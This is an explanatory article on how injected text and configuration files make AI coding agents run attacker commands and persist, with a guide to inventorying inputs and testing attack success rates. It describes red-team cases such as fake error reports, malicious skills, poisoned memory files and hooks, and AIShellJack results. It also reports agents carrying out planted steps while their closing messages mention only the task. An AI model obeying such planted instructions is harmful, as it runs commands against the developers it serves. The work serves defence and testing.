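# Injected shell commands and persistence in AI coding tools: how the attacks work and how to defend against them

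## How a coding agent turns text into commands

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run shell commands to finish a programming task. The shell is the program that takes a command typed in a terminal window and has the operating system carry it out. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent. Developers use them to fix bugs, install libraries, run tests and review other people's changes. These agents commonly run on the developer's own computer, with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the command line.

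The way the agent normally works creates two security problems. First, the agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as downloaded code, bug reports and web pages, and an attacker who can write some of that text may be able to turn it into a command. Second, the attacker may leave behind a change that lets their influence outlast the session in which it began, which is called persistence.

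### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a JavaScript project and types "run the tests and fix whatever fails". The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the model's context. The model only produces text, so the harness also checks permissions and carries out the model's tool calls.

The harness first builds the context, of which the developer's sentence is only a small part. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's context as a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Ahead of the developer's sentence, the Codex harness inserts a description of the sandbox (the limits that the operating system enforces on what a command can reach), standing "user instructions" gathered from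 several sources, and a note of the current folder and shell. The model also receives a list of tools, including a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md, which holds standing guidance for the project, and the opening part of MEMORY.md, where the agent keeps notes for later sessions.

The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call. Here it produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the shell tool and gives `npm test` as the command. The computer has not run the command yet.

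The harness then checks permissions. In Claude Code, rules can approve some tools and commands in advance and block others, and the permission mode determines how the rest are handled. In manual mode, the harness asks the user before every file edit and shell command. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode instead, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Many tools also offer auto-approval, which lets the agent run commands without asking each time. If the check refuses a command, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries something else.

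If the command passes, the harness sends it to the shell and appends the output to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar session, in which the first test run shows three failures. The model then issues tool calls to read the source file and its test file, edit the source and run the tests again. When all three pass, it writes a closing message without a tool call, which ends the loop. Anthropic counts each of these round trips as a turn, while OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer.

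Each new request that Codex sends to the model contains the whole previous request, with the latest items added at the end. A sentence from a file that the agent opened early on is therefore still in the context when the model picks its fortieth command. The harness summarizes older material only when the context approaches the model's maximum length.

The permission check applies to the command, but the same command can do different things in different projects. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* demonstrates how an attacker can exploit this kind of gap. An agent reviewing a pull request (a change that an outsider proposes to a project) installed a library that the request had added, and the installation ran the researchers' code.

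### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept when chatbots were starting to search the web. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can write a page the model will retrieve can give instructions to a model someone else is using. They compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code, and they already listed code repositories among the places an attacker could plant it.

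David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is misleading to group the two attacks together, as security engineers tend to do. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types a fragment of database language into a web form and a careless application passes it on as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine keeps the query apart from the user's input and can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. The developer's request, the instruction file, the test output and a comment in the source code all become one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next one.

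Role labels are supposed to make up for this. Model developers train their models to obey text labelled as user input and to treat text labelled as tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether the labels have that effect inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels themselves. The researchers then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the models had relied on the label, the probe should have given "user" a probability close to zero. Instead, it gave "user" a probability of 76–88% across four models and "tool" never more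 than 20%, so text that sounded like a user still registered as user text.

Attacks succeeded more often when the model represented the planted command more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where this misperception was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The four probed models are fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

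Models do often refuse injected instructions, however. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a conventional injection almost never worked on five of six models. A less familiar kind, which imitated the model's own reasoning, succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to recognise known attacks but not to track where text comes from. If so, a good score against familiar injections is weak evidence about new ones.

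Newer models resist injection considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This large improvement weakens any claim that injection simply works, but it doesn't give the same kind of assurance as a parameterised query. An attacker can easily plant text in many places, and a single command may be enough. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that somebody with fewer privileges can induce to act for them. If the confusion has no complete cure, the remaining option is to limit how likely it is and how much harm it can do.

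### A formal definition and a threat model

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a five-part definition specific to coding tools. The right-hand column below applies it to the request to run the tests.

| Part of the definition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction (*I*) | What the developer asks for in a task *t* | "Run the tests and fix whatever fails" |
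| Codebase (*C*) | The files the developer is working on | The JavaScript project |
| External resources (*R*) | Outside material brought in for the task | A file of coding rules from a public collection |
| Payload (*P*-payload) | A malicious instruction embedded in *R* | A line in the rules file that calls for an extra step |
| Unauthorised command (*P*-cmd) | A terminal command that serves the attacker | A command that copies an access key to a stranger's server |

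Given *I*, *C* and *R*, the attacker embeds the payload in *R*. The attack succeeds if the agent executes the unauthorised command while completing *t*, and fails if the agent ignores the payload or refuses the command. An attack can succeed without disrupting the original task, so the tests may well pass and the developer may see nothing unusual.

The threat model assumes an attacker who can change the external resources but has no access to the developer's machine or editor, and so can influence the agent only through planted text. Sometimes the developer brings this text in by importing a rules file or cloning a repository, but the agent may also fetch it without being asked. NVIDIA's researchers quote standing instructions in Cursor that encouraged the model to consult pull requests and issues (bug reports and feature requests), which any outsider can open on many public projects.

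Liu and colleagues also assume that the developer has turned on auto-approval, which they say is common practice and necessary for large-scale automated testing. Their success rates of up to 84% therefore apply to agents that run commands without human approval. A tool that asks before each command is safer, although Liu and colleagues note that attacks can still succeed against such tools.

The definition covers only commands that the agent executes, so it misses attacks in which the agent quietly writes harmful code into a source file that the developer runs later. NVIDIA recommends that anyone who designs or assesses such a tool assume the attacker controls the model's output and everything downstream of it. The assessor then has to work out what the harness would do with the worst tool call the model could produce.

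### Two routes to execution

In the attacks that Liu and colleagues define, planted text enters the context and the model generates the command as a tool call. The permission check may then stop the call.

A harness also runs commands listed in configuration files, without the model choosing them. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set event, such as the start of a session. The harness may also launch a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that gives the agent tools or data through a standard interface. Many tools read these settings from files in the project folder so that teams can share them. Anthropic's sample code, for example, loads instruction files, skills (shareable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts) and hooks from the current directory. A project from a stranger can therefore include hooks that the stranger wrote.

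The model does not decide whether hooks run. They run outside its context, as Anthropic explains, and a session-start hook runs while the session is still starting up. The main safeguard is the trust dialog, the confirmation prompt a tool shows before it works in a newly opened folder. This safeguard has sometimes failed. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099) that let a project's configuration file trigger code before the dialog appeared.

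The distinction determines which defences are relevant. Even if a model refused every injection, the configuration route would still be open. The harness is conventional software, so its vendor can patch a particular hole, but nobody can yet do the same for the model's tendency to mistake the source of an instruction.

The routes can also combine, as when an injection leads the model to edit a configuration file and the harness then acts on the edit. The 2026 article describes a flaw of this type in GitHub Copilot that let planted text switch on auto-approval. Permission to write to the tool's configuration is therefore almost as dangerous as permission to run commands.

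### Where an attacker's influence can persist

An attacker who gets a command to run can use it to set up later access. The most familiar way is to change the operating system. In the tests that Liu and colleagues describe, hijacked assistants created new user accounts, changed authentication settings and installed cron jobs, which are commands that a Unix system runs on a schedule. These changes no longer depend on the coding agent and would remain if it were uninstalled. Incident responders also look for them after any other intrusion.

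The tool's own configuration is a less obvious place for an attack to persist. An added hook, an unfamiliar MCP server or a loosened permission rule takes effect the next time the developer uses the tool. A generic malware scan may well miss the change, because the file is a legitimate settings file and the tool is doing what its settings specify.

An attacker can persist by planting plain prose, rather than code, in an instruction or memory file. This is less certain to work than a scheduled job because the model has to follow the text, but there is a new chance of that each time the file loads. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. It also includes CLAUDE.md afresh in each request, so a line planted there survives the summarising that might drop a line from a web page. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and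 colleagues, 2026) distinguishes files that load automatically from files that an instruction file only refers to, which enter the context only if the agent opens them. The paper found that agents rarely overwrote their own trusted files when outside text told them to, but that text already in those files could steer later sessions.

One attack can use several of these places. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious npm package altered both Claude Code's memory files and a hook that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The effect persisted across projects, sessions and reboots. Anthropic blocked that particular method in Claude Code version 2.1.50.

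Gadgil and colleagues compare passing and lasting injections to two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers an attacker's script to a visitor and the visitor's browser runs it as the site's own. In the reflected form, the script is part of the request, usually in a link, and the site includes it only in the response to that request. In the stored form, the attacker submits the script in a comment, for example, and the site saves it, so every later visitor's browser runs it. An ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the reflected form because it acts when the agent retrieves the poisoned material during a particular task. An injection that reaches an instruction or memory file resembles the stored form because every session that loads the file also loads the injection, with no further effort from the attacker. If a developer commits a poisoned CLAUDE.md to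 a shared repository, colleagues who download the project receive the injection too.

The analogy is less useful for finding a defence. A website can encode saved comments so that browsers display them without running them, but nobody can neutralise an instruction file in the same way, because it is useful only if the model follows it. An injection that was only in the conversation can also survive closing the terminal, because when a developer resumes a saved Claude Code session, the harness restores the earlier context, including the files the agent had read.

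## Listing everything an attacker could write that the agent will read

An input inventory lists every source that can put text into a coding agent's context or give its harness something to run. An attacker may not need to break into any of these sources, so the inventory records who can write to each one and what the agent could do after reading it.

### How to build the inventory

The easiest place to start is a real session. A developer gives the agent an ordinary task, and the team notes what the harness loaded at the start, what the agent opened or fetched along the way, and which programs the harness launched. The team then adds anything its settings allow that this session happened not to use, including settings in the developer's home folder. For each source, it answers four questions:

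1. Who can write to it? The answer is whoever originally wrote the text, which may not be the service that delivers it.
2. Does it load automatically? Some sources load in every session, some when the agent decides to look, and some only when the developer asks.
3. Does anyone review it before the agent reads it? A review covers only the version that the reviewer saw.
4. What can the agent do after reading it? This depends mostly on the session's permissions, and it covers every later command in the session as well as the next one.

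The most urgent sources are those that strangers can write to, that nobody reviews, and that the agent reads in a session where it can run commands without approval. The team should redo the list whenever someone adds a skill, plugin or MCP server, or loosens a permission.

### A worked example

Suppose four developers maintain a booking website in a public JavaScript repository. Their agent can run tests and install packages without asking, but needs approval for other commands. They have copied a file of coding rules from a public collection and installed one community skill and one plugin (a bundle that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers). They have also connected the agent to an error tracker, which collects crash reports from the live site.

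| Source | Who can write to it | When it loads | Who reviews it first | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, README and file names | The team, and outsiders whose changes the team merges | When the agent lists or opens files | A teammate, at each merge | The agent edits code, runs tests and installs packages |
| Project settings and Git settings | The team, or whoever supplied a copy of the folder | When the harness or Git starts | A teammate checks shared settings; nobody checks local Git settings | The harness or Git runs a command without the model choosing it |
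| Imported rule file | Contributors to the public collection, until the team copies it | Every session | One developer, at import | The text influences every later task |
| Community skill | Its publisher, or anyone who takes over its repository | When the agent judges it relevant | Nobody | The agent runs the skill's scripts as the developer |
| Plugin | The owner of its repository | At the start, and after each update | The marketplace, for one version | The plugin adds hooks or MCP servers |
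| MCP server program | Its maintainers | At the start | Nobody | The program runs on the developer's machine |
| Error reports | Anyone who can visit the website | When the agent queries the tracker | Nobody | The agent tries to fix an invented error |
| Web pages | Anyone | When the agent searches or follows a link | Nobody | The agent follows instructions on the page |
| Packages | The maintainers of each package and of everything it depends on | When the agent installs them | An automated check for known flaws | Installation scripts run without a prompt |
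| The coding tool's releases | The vendor, and anyone who gets code into its release process | At each automatic update | The vendor | New code runs with all the tool's permissions |

Error reports are more exposed than the source code, which the team reviews most carefully. Any visitor can write an error report and nobody checks it, yet developers may think of the tracker as internal because they have to log in to see it. The repository also receives issues and pull requests, which matter most when an automated agent reads them in a build pipeline.

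Published vulnerabilities show why the less obvious entries belong in the table. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf that let an attacker place instructions in a file name (CVE-2025-36730). In Cursor, an attacker could take over the agent through an unread message in a connected Slack channel (CVE-2025-54135). Cursor versions before 2.0 could also run commands after visiting a malicious website (CVE-2026-31854). Git settings are a more recent addition. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were unpatched at publication. A zip file or shared folder can include the sender's local Git settings, but an ordinary clone does not copy them.

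### Error reports and other data from strangers

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated an attack it calls agentjacking, which uses false error reports. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that websites using the error tracker Sentry contain a public key so that visitors' browsers can send in crash reports. Anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Tenet made its false reports look like Sentry's own repair advice when an agent read them through Sentry's MCP server. If a developer asked the agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

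Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, so the attack worked outside the laboratory. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with usable keys, but this is weaker evidence of danger because an organisation is at risk only if one of its agents reads the error reports and can act on them.

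The agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. According to Tenet, as reported by Forkast, Sentry responded by blocking one specific piece of text and declined a deeper fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, since an error tracker has to accept reports from strangers' browsers. Although the team in the example can't control who writes to the error tracker either, it can change what the agent can do after reading from it.

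If a team connects its coding agent to a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can write to the agent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks through email on an office assistant. An attacker could extract a company's data by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it. Copilot retrieved the email while answering a legitimate request and then leaked the data. Microsoft fixed the three variants between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

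### Skills

A skill is supposed to give the agent instructions, unlike an error report, which is supposed to be data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that this makes malicious skills harder to stop than ordinary indirect injections, because a skill file has no boundary between data and instructions for a defence to enforce.

Li and colleagues sort the threats into seven categories, containing 19 scenarios, across three layers:

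| Layer | Categories |
|---|---|
| How a malicious skill reaches users and gains authority | Supply chain compromise; consent abuse |
| What the skill can do once active | Prompt injection; code execution; data exfiltration (sending private data out) |
| How the effects outlast the session or reach other agents | Persistence; propagation between agents |

Consent abuse is less familiar than the other categories. A user typically approves a skill once, and the skill then keeps broad permissions without asking again. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used these lasting permissions to run ransomware through a skill. In the inventory, approval at installation should therefore not count as a review of everything the skill does later.

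The format also does not require a skill to declare, in a form the harness can enforce, which files or network connections it needs. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024, limited each plugin to the operations it had declared. Plugins ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. What a skill can access depends on the product that runs it. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but can have the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. Without a binding declaration, a team should assume a skill can do anything the agent can.

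#### What Snyk's scan found

Snyk (2026), a company that sells software security tools, scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found at least one critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Most came from ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. ClawHub skills can also work in Claude Code and Cursor. Anyone with a skill file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there without a security review or a signature.

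Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues describe Snyk's method in more detail in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. They scanned every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most used on a second site, skills.sh, using fixed rules together with language models acting as judges. On ClawHub, the scanner flagged 2.6% of skills for prompt injection, 5.3% for malicious code and 10.9% for suspicious downloads, the three categories that counted as critical. A skill could fall into more than one category.

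Not all of these flags indicate an attack. The suspicious-download category, for example, includes software from unfamiliar GitHub users, who can be honest developers with small projects. The researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, about 2% of the total. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. At least eight were still available when Snyk published its findings.

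The headline on Snyk's original post, which includes "Prompt Injection in 36%" and "1467 Malicious Payloads", is misleading. The 1,467 skills, or 36.8%, are those with a security flaw of any severity. The post also reports hardcoded passwords and keys in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, while the research version gives 0.7%. The higher number may be a copying error, since 10.9% is also the rate for suspicious downloads.

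Snyk's claim that its critical detectors catch 90–100% of malicious skills is hard to assess. The researchers found the 76 malicious skills by checking skills the scanner had already flagged, so the test set left out any it had missed. The scanner raised no critical flags on the top 100 skills on skills.sh, but Snyk had tuned it to avoid false alarms on popular, legitimate skills.

Despite these problems, the study is good evidence that an open marketplace carried malicious skills, and at least 76 of the skills Snyk examined were malicious. It doesn't establish how many people installed them or how many attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a much larger count from the same month, at least 1,184 skills compromised by one campaign in a major marketplace. Another campaign, in July 2026, stole cloud credentials and other keys from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations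 before anyone disrupted it.

An installed malicious skill also has a good chance of working. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 adversarial skill files. The files succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code. The rates on other agents could be quite different.

### Plugins that change after approval

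A team can review a plugin and still run different code later. Red Hat (2026) describes a setup for Claude Code plugins that doesn't pin versions, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its repository contains at the time. One malicious change would reach everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

The usual defense is pinning, in which the marketplace records the commit (a snapshot of the code) that someone reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit. A commit's identifier is computed from its contents, so different code should have a different identifier.

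AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, showed that four major agents requested the pinned commit but did not check which code they had received. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin still appeared intact. The attacker might be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository. The victim did not have to click anything. A trustworthy marketplace could not fully prevent the attack, because the flaw was in the agent.

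The repair is a simple check in which the agent compares the code it has actually installed with the pin and stops if they differ (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Digital Matters checked vendor pages on 27 September and found no fix for GitHub Copilot (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026). Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and will not patch it.

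AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and advertises in the same post that its customers were unaffected. But its central finding has outside support, because the public changelog for Codex 0.146.0 lists a check of this kind. Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw, so a team that relies on CVE alerts could have missed it.

### Harmful parts that arrive after inspection

Even a correctly pinned repository can be dangerous if it downloads something else when it runs. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, that used Claude Code with a GitHub repository that looked clean because the harmful part was not in it. The agent's work on the project later triggered a download of that part, which could give the attacker a reverse shell, a connection for sending commands to the victim's machine.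 The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

Some skills do the same thing openly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, depended on outside content that could change their behaviour. One skill for the website Moltbook told the agent to download fresh instructions from the site regularly. This is dangerous even if the current instructions are harmless, because the site's operator could replace them at any time without a new review. The inventory should have a separate row for each address that a skill downloads from.

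Packages raise the same issue, but an agent may also add them on its own initiative. Tencent (2026) calls packages added this way "ghost dependencies". An attacker can study which packages a particular model tends to choose in a given situation, then exploit a known flaw in one of them or poison it. Tencent offers its own product against this risk, but its point still affects how a team fills in the table, because a list of the packages already in the project leaves out those the agent might add later. Poisoned packages can also spread worms such as Mini Shai-Hulud.

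### The coding tool's own releases

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The instructions were for the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon traced the breach to an access token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and Amazon published the result as version 1.84.0. According to the CVE record (CVE-2025-8217), a mistake in the attacker's code kept it from reaching the assistant. Amazon removed the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0.

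Developers who installed version 1.84.0 received it from the correct publisher through the normal update channel, so they had not been careless. A team could wait a few days before accepting each release to give other people time to notice problems, but waiting also delays security fixes. Release notes do not always help a team decide, because they can omit those fixes. Digital Matters read the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 and found no mention of the Plugin4Shell fix.

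### What provenance, pinning, signing and review can catch

A provenance check shows where an item came from and who published it. It can expose impostors, such as the skills Snyk found with names resembling ClawHub's own. It is less useful when an attacker takes over the real source. A check on the compromised Amazon Q release would have correctly identified Amazon as the publisher. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were vulnerable to takeover through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected.

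Pinning with verification prevents a publisher or intruder from silently replacing code after review. If the reviewed version is already malicious, pinning keeps it in place. Pinning also doesn't control what the reviewed version downloads, and it delays security updates until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin.

A publisher signs a release by marking it with a secret cryptographic key, and the agent checks this signature before installing the release. Someone who takes over the repository but lacks the key cannot produce a valid signature. Signing fails if the attacker steals the key or gets malicious code into the release before the publisher signs it. Signing may also be unavailable. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a shared format for agent plugins, and Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026) notes that the format has no mechanism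 for verifying a plugin's claimed author.

Review is the only one of these checks that considers what the text or code would do. A careful reviewer may notice that a document-formatting skill asks for cloud credentials. But reviewers can overlook invisible characters, and they cannot inspect content that does not exist yet. They also struggle with volume. New skills on ClawHub rose from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to more than 500 a day in early February. An automated scan helps reviewers decide what to read first, but a clean result does not replace their approval.

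All four checks work best on items with fixed versions, such as plugins, packages and rule files. They offer little protection against error reports, messages and web pages, which strangers can write moments before the agent reads them. For those sources, the team has to decide whether the agent needs the text and which permissions the agent should have in any session where it reads that text.

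## Testing how often injected text becomes a command

To measure how often an agent acts on injected text, a team plants harmless instructions in the inventoried sources where an attacker could plant text, gives the agent ordinary work and records what happens on the machine. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

### What to record

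An agent's account of a session is poor evidence of what it did. It can run a planted command, finish the real task and mention only the task in its closing message. It can also recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. In one test by Liu and colleagues, Cursor called a planted change to the machine's login settings a sensitive operation and asked the user to review it, but still proposed the command. A tester who scored only the text might have counted this as caution.

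Liu and colleagues' automated test, AIShellJack, records what the agent does. It logs every terminal command the agent starts, with its arguments and the time, and saves the project as the agent left it. The changed files matter because some planted instructions do their damage through code that the developer runs later. When the researchers asked the agent to put the harmful step in a source file, 277 of 314 runs left malicious patterns in the code.

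AIShellJack does not save files outside the project. A team's own test should save them, because scheduled jobs, user accounts and the agent's personal settings are all stored there.

### Building a test

A small version needs one spare machine and a few days' work:

1. Set up a disposable virtual machine with the tool version, model and permission settings that the developers use. Put fake credentials on it, and let it connect only to the model's provider and to servers the team controls.
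2. Pick a source from the inventory and an ordinary task that leads the agent to read it.
3. Plant an instruction whose effect is harmless and could not arise from the task itself, such as creating an empty file with a random name. Other instructions can stand in for worse actions, by reading a fake key or adding a marked line to a settings file.
4. Save a snapshot of the disk, start the task, and log every process and network connection from outside the agent. Afterwards, compare the disk with the snapshot.
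5. Run the same task without the planted text. If the harmless action still appears, the test is picking up something other than the attack.
6. Reset the machine and repeat both runs, because a model can respond differently to the same text.
7. Revise the instructions that failed and try again, keeping count of the attempts, as a determined attacker would.

Each run then needs a label. Liu and colleagues use four: the attack succeeded, the agent ran no commands, it ran only harmless ones, or it started the attack but did not finish. A team that tests with its normal permission settings should add a fifth, for runs in which the harness blocked a command the model tried to run. In such a run the permission check worked, but the model still followed the injected instructions, so the attack could succeed under looser settings.

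### How AIShellJack works

AIShellJack takes its attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. MITRE, an American non-profit, groups these methods, called techniques, by goal, such as discovery (finding out what is on a machine), credential access or persistence. Using a catalogue keeps researchers from testing only the attacks they happen to think of.

The commands came from Atomic Red Team, a free library of small tests by the security company Red Canary. Defenders normally run these tests to see whether their antivirus and monitoring tools detect them. Each test pairs a description of an action with a command that performs it. Liu and colleagues took the Linux tests, replaced malicious-sounding descriptions with neutral technical ones, and planted the descriptions. In most cases they withheld the command, so the agent had to work it out for itself,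 and used the original to check the agent's answer. This produced 314 payloads covering 70 techniques.

The researchers planted the payloads in five coding rule files from a popular public collection and matched each file with a real GitHub project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. The projects covered TypeScript, C++, a Chrome extension and two kinds of Python work.

For each case, a script opened a fresh copy of the editor, loaded the project and the poisoned rule file, and gave the agent 180 seconds to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. Both products, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, had auto-approval on and no blocked commands. The researchers ran all five projects on Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model automatically, and then tried four other combinations of editor and model on the TypeScript project. These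 nine set-ups gave 2,826 results, with one run per case.

### What the tools of mid-2025 did

On Cursor's Auto mode, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The agent ran at least one command in 75–88% of cases, so when it used the terminal at all, it usually carried out the planted instruction. Results on the TypeScript project differed more by editor and model:

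| Editor | Auto mode | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 83.4% | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | Not available | 52.2% | 41.1% |

The paper also gives a lower figure for Cursor with Gemini, 73.9%, which may be the correct one because it comes from a breakdown of outcomes that adds up to 100%. With either figure, Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor and the less vulnerable one in Copilot, so the editor evidently made a large difference. A team therefore has to test the product it uses, since a result for the model alone may not apply to it.

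In 44.9% of runs, Copilot with Gemini used the terminal for ordinary development work without carrying out the planted step. These runs are better evidence of resistance than runs without any commands, in which the agent may only have edited files. Liu and colleagues could not see the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell how often an agent recognised an attack and how often it overlooked one.

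#### Results by type of attack

Persistence techniques succeeded in 116 of 185 runs (62.7%) on Cursor's Auto mode. The runs tested 37 payloads in each of five projects, and the number that worked ranged from 16 in each of the two Python projects to 30 in the C++ project. One payload was an instruction to rewrite the file that controls which keys can log in to the machine remotely. Four of the five combinations of editor and model rewrote the file, three after making a temporary backup. Copilot with Gemini did not follow the instruction and continued installing packages.

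All of this is persistence in the operating system. Testing for poisoned memory takes at least two sessions, one in which the agent might save the planted text and another in which it might act on it.

Among the larger categories, discovery techniques succeeded most often, at 91.1%, and exfiltration least often, at 55.6%. Initial access scored 93.3%, but that category contains only three payloads. The category counts add up to 382 rather than 314 because one payload can serve several goals. For example, a scheduled job can give an attacker higher privileges and keep their code running. Because of this overlap, averaging the category rates does not give the overall rate.

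### Checking the measure

An agent rarely runs the exact command in the answer key, so AIShellJack splits the expected and executed commands into parts and calculates the share of expected parts that appear in what the agent ran. A list of 26 equivalent pairs allows for substitutions, such as one download program for another. A second list identifies 13 patterns of routine setup, such as changing folders.

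An attack counts as successful if the share of the expected command's parts that match reaches 0.2. For a five-part command, one match is enough. A second, looser rule accepts any match that is not routine setup, so the threshold matters only when every matching part is setup. Liu and colleagues developed these rules by starting with exact matches on 300 sample results and relaxing the threshold until the classification stopped improving. They validated the rules on another 200 results.

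Such a loose rule could easily count innocent behaviour as an attack, because agents routinely search folders and list files, and many discovery payloads ask for little more than that. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 339 randomly chosen results and found that the automatic classification was right 99.1% of the time. This is reassuring, although they already knew the commands might be malicious. The paper does not describe a control run without planted text, which would have shown directly how often ordinary work produces a match.

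The hand check also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. Applying that share lowers the highest result from 84.1% to about 75% and the lowest from 41.1% to about 37%. Liu and colleagues defend the broader count, arguing that many commands do damage without finishing and that running any part of one shows the attacker controls the agent. The broader count is the right one for judging whether a model obeys planted text, but the stricter count is better for estimating damage.

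Running each case once is a more serious limitation, because one run is not enough to tell whether a particular payload works every time or one time in three. It also makes results for small categories, such as the nine exfiltration payloads, quite uncertain. With all 314 payloads, the margin of error for an overall rate is roughly four to six percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between Cursor and Copilot.

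#### Wording made the largest difference

Liu and colleagues tested 20 payloads while varying the developer's request. They reworded it, stopped mentioning the rule file, and then asked for a different task. At least 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded each time. The harness loaded the poisoned file or the agent found it regardless of what the developer typed, so telling developers to phrase their requests carefully is unlikely to help.

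Changing how the planted text presented its instruction had a much larger effect. The same 20 actions succeeded 19 times with one presentation, once with another and never with a third. The sample is small and comes from one category, but the difference between 0 and 19 successes is too large to be chance. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model's response to text depends heavily on what the text sounds like.

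A team that tries one wording and sees no successes may therefore have just chosen a weak one. AIShellJack used plain, undisguised language, so a more skilled attacker might have done better against the same tools.

### Where current models stand

AIShellJack's rates come from tests of products that are now more than a year old. Newer models do much better in the tests their developers publish in system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany a release. These tests differ in what the agent is doing and how many tries the attacker gets, and both greatly affect the results.

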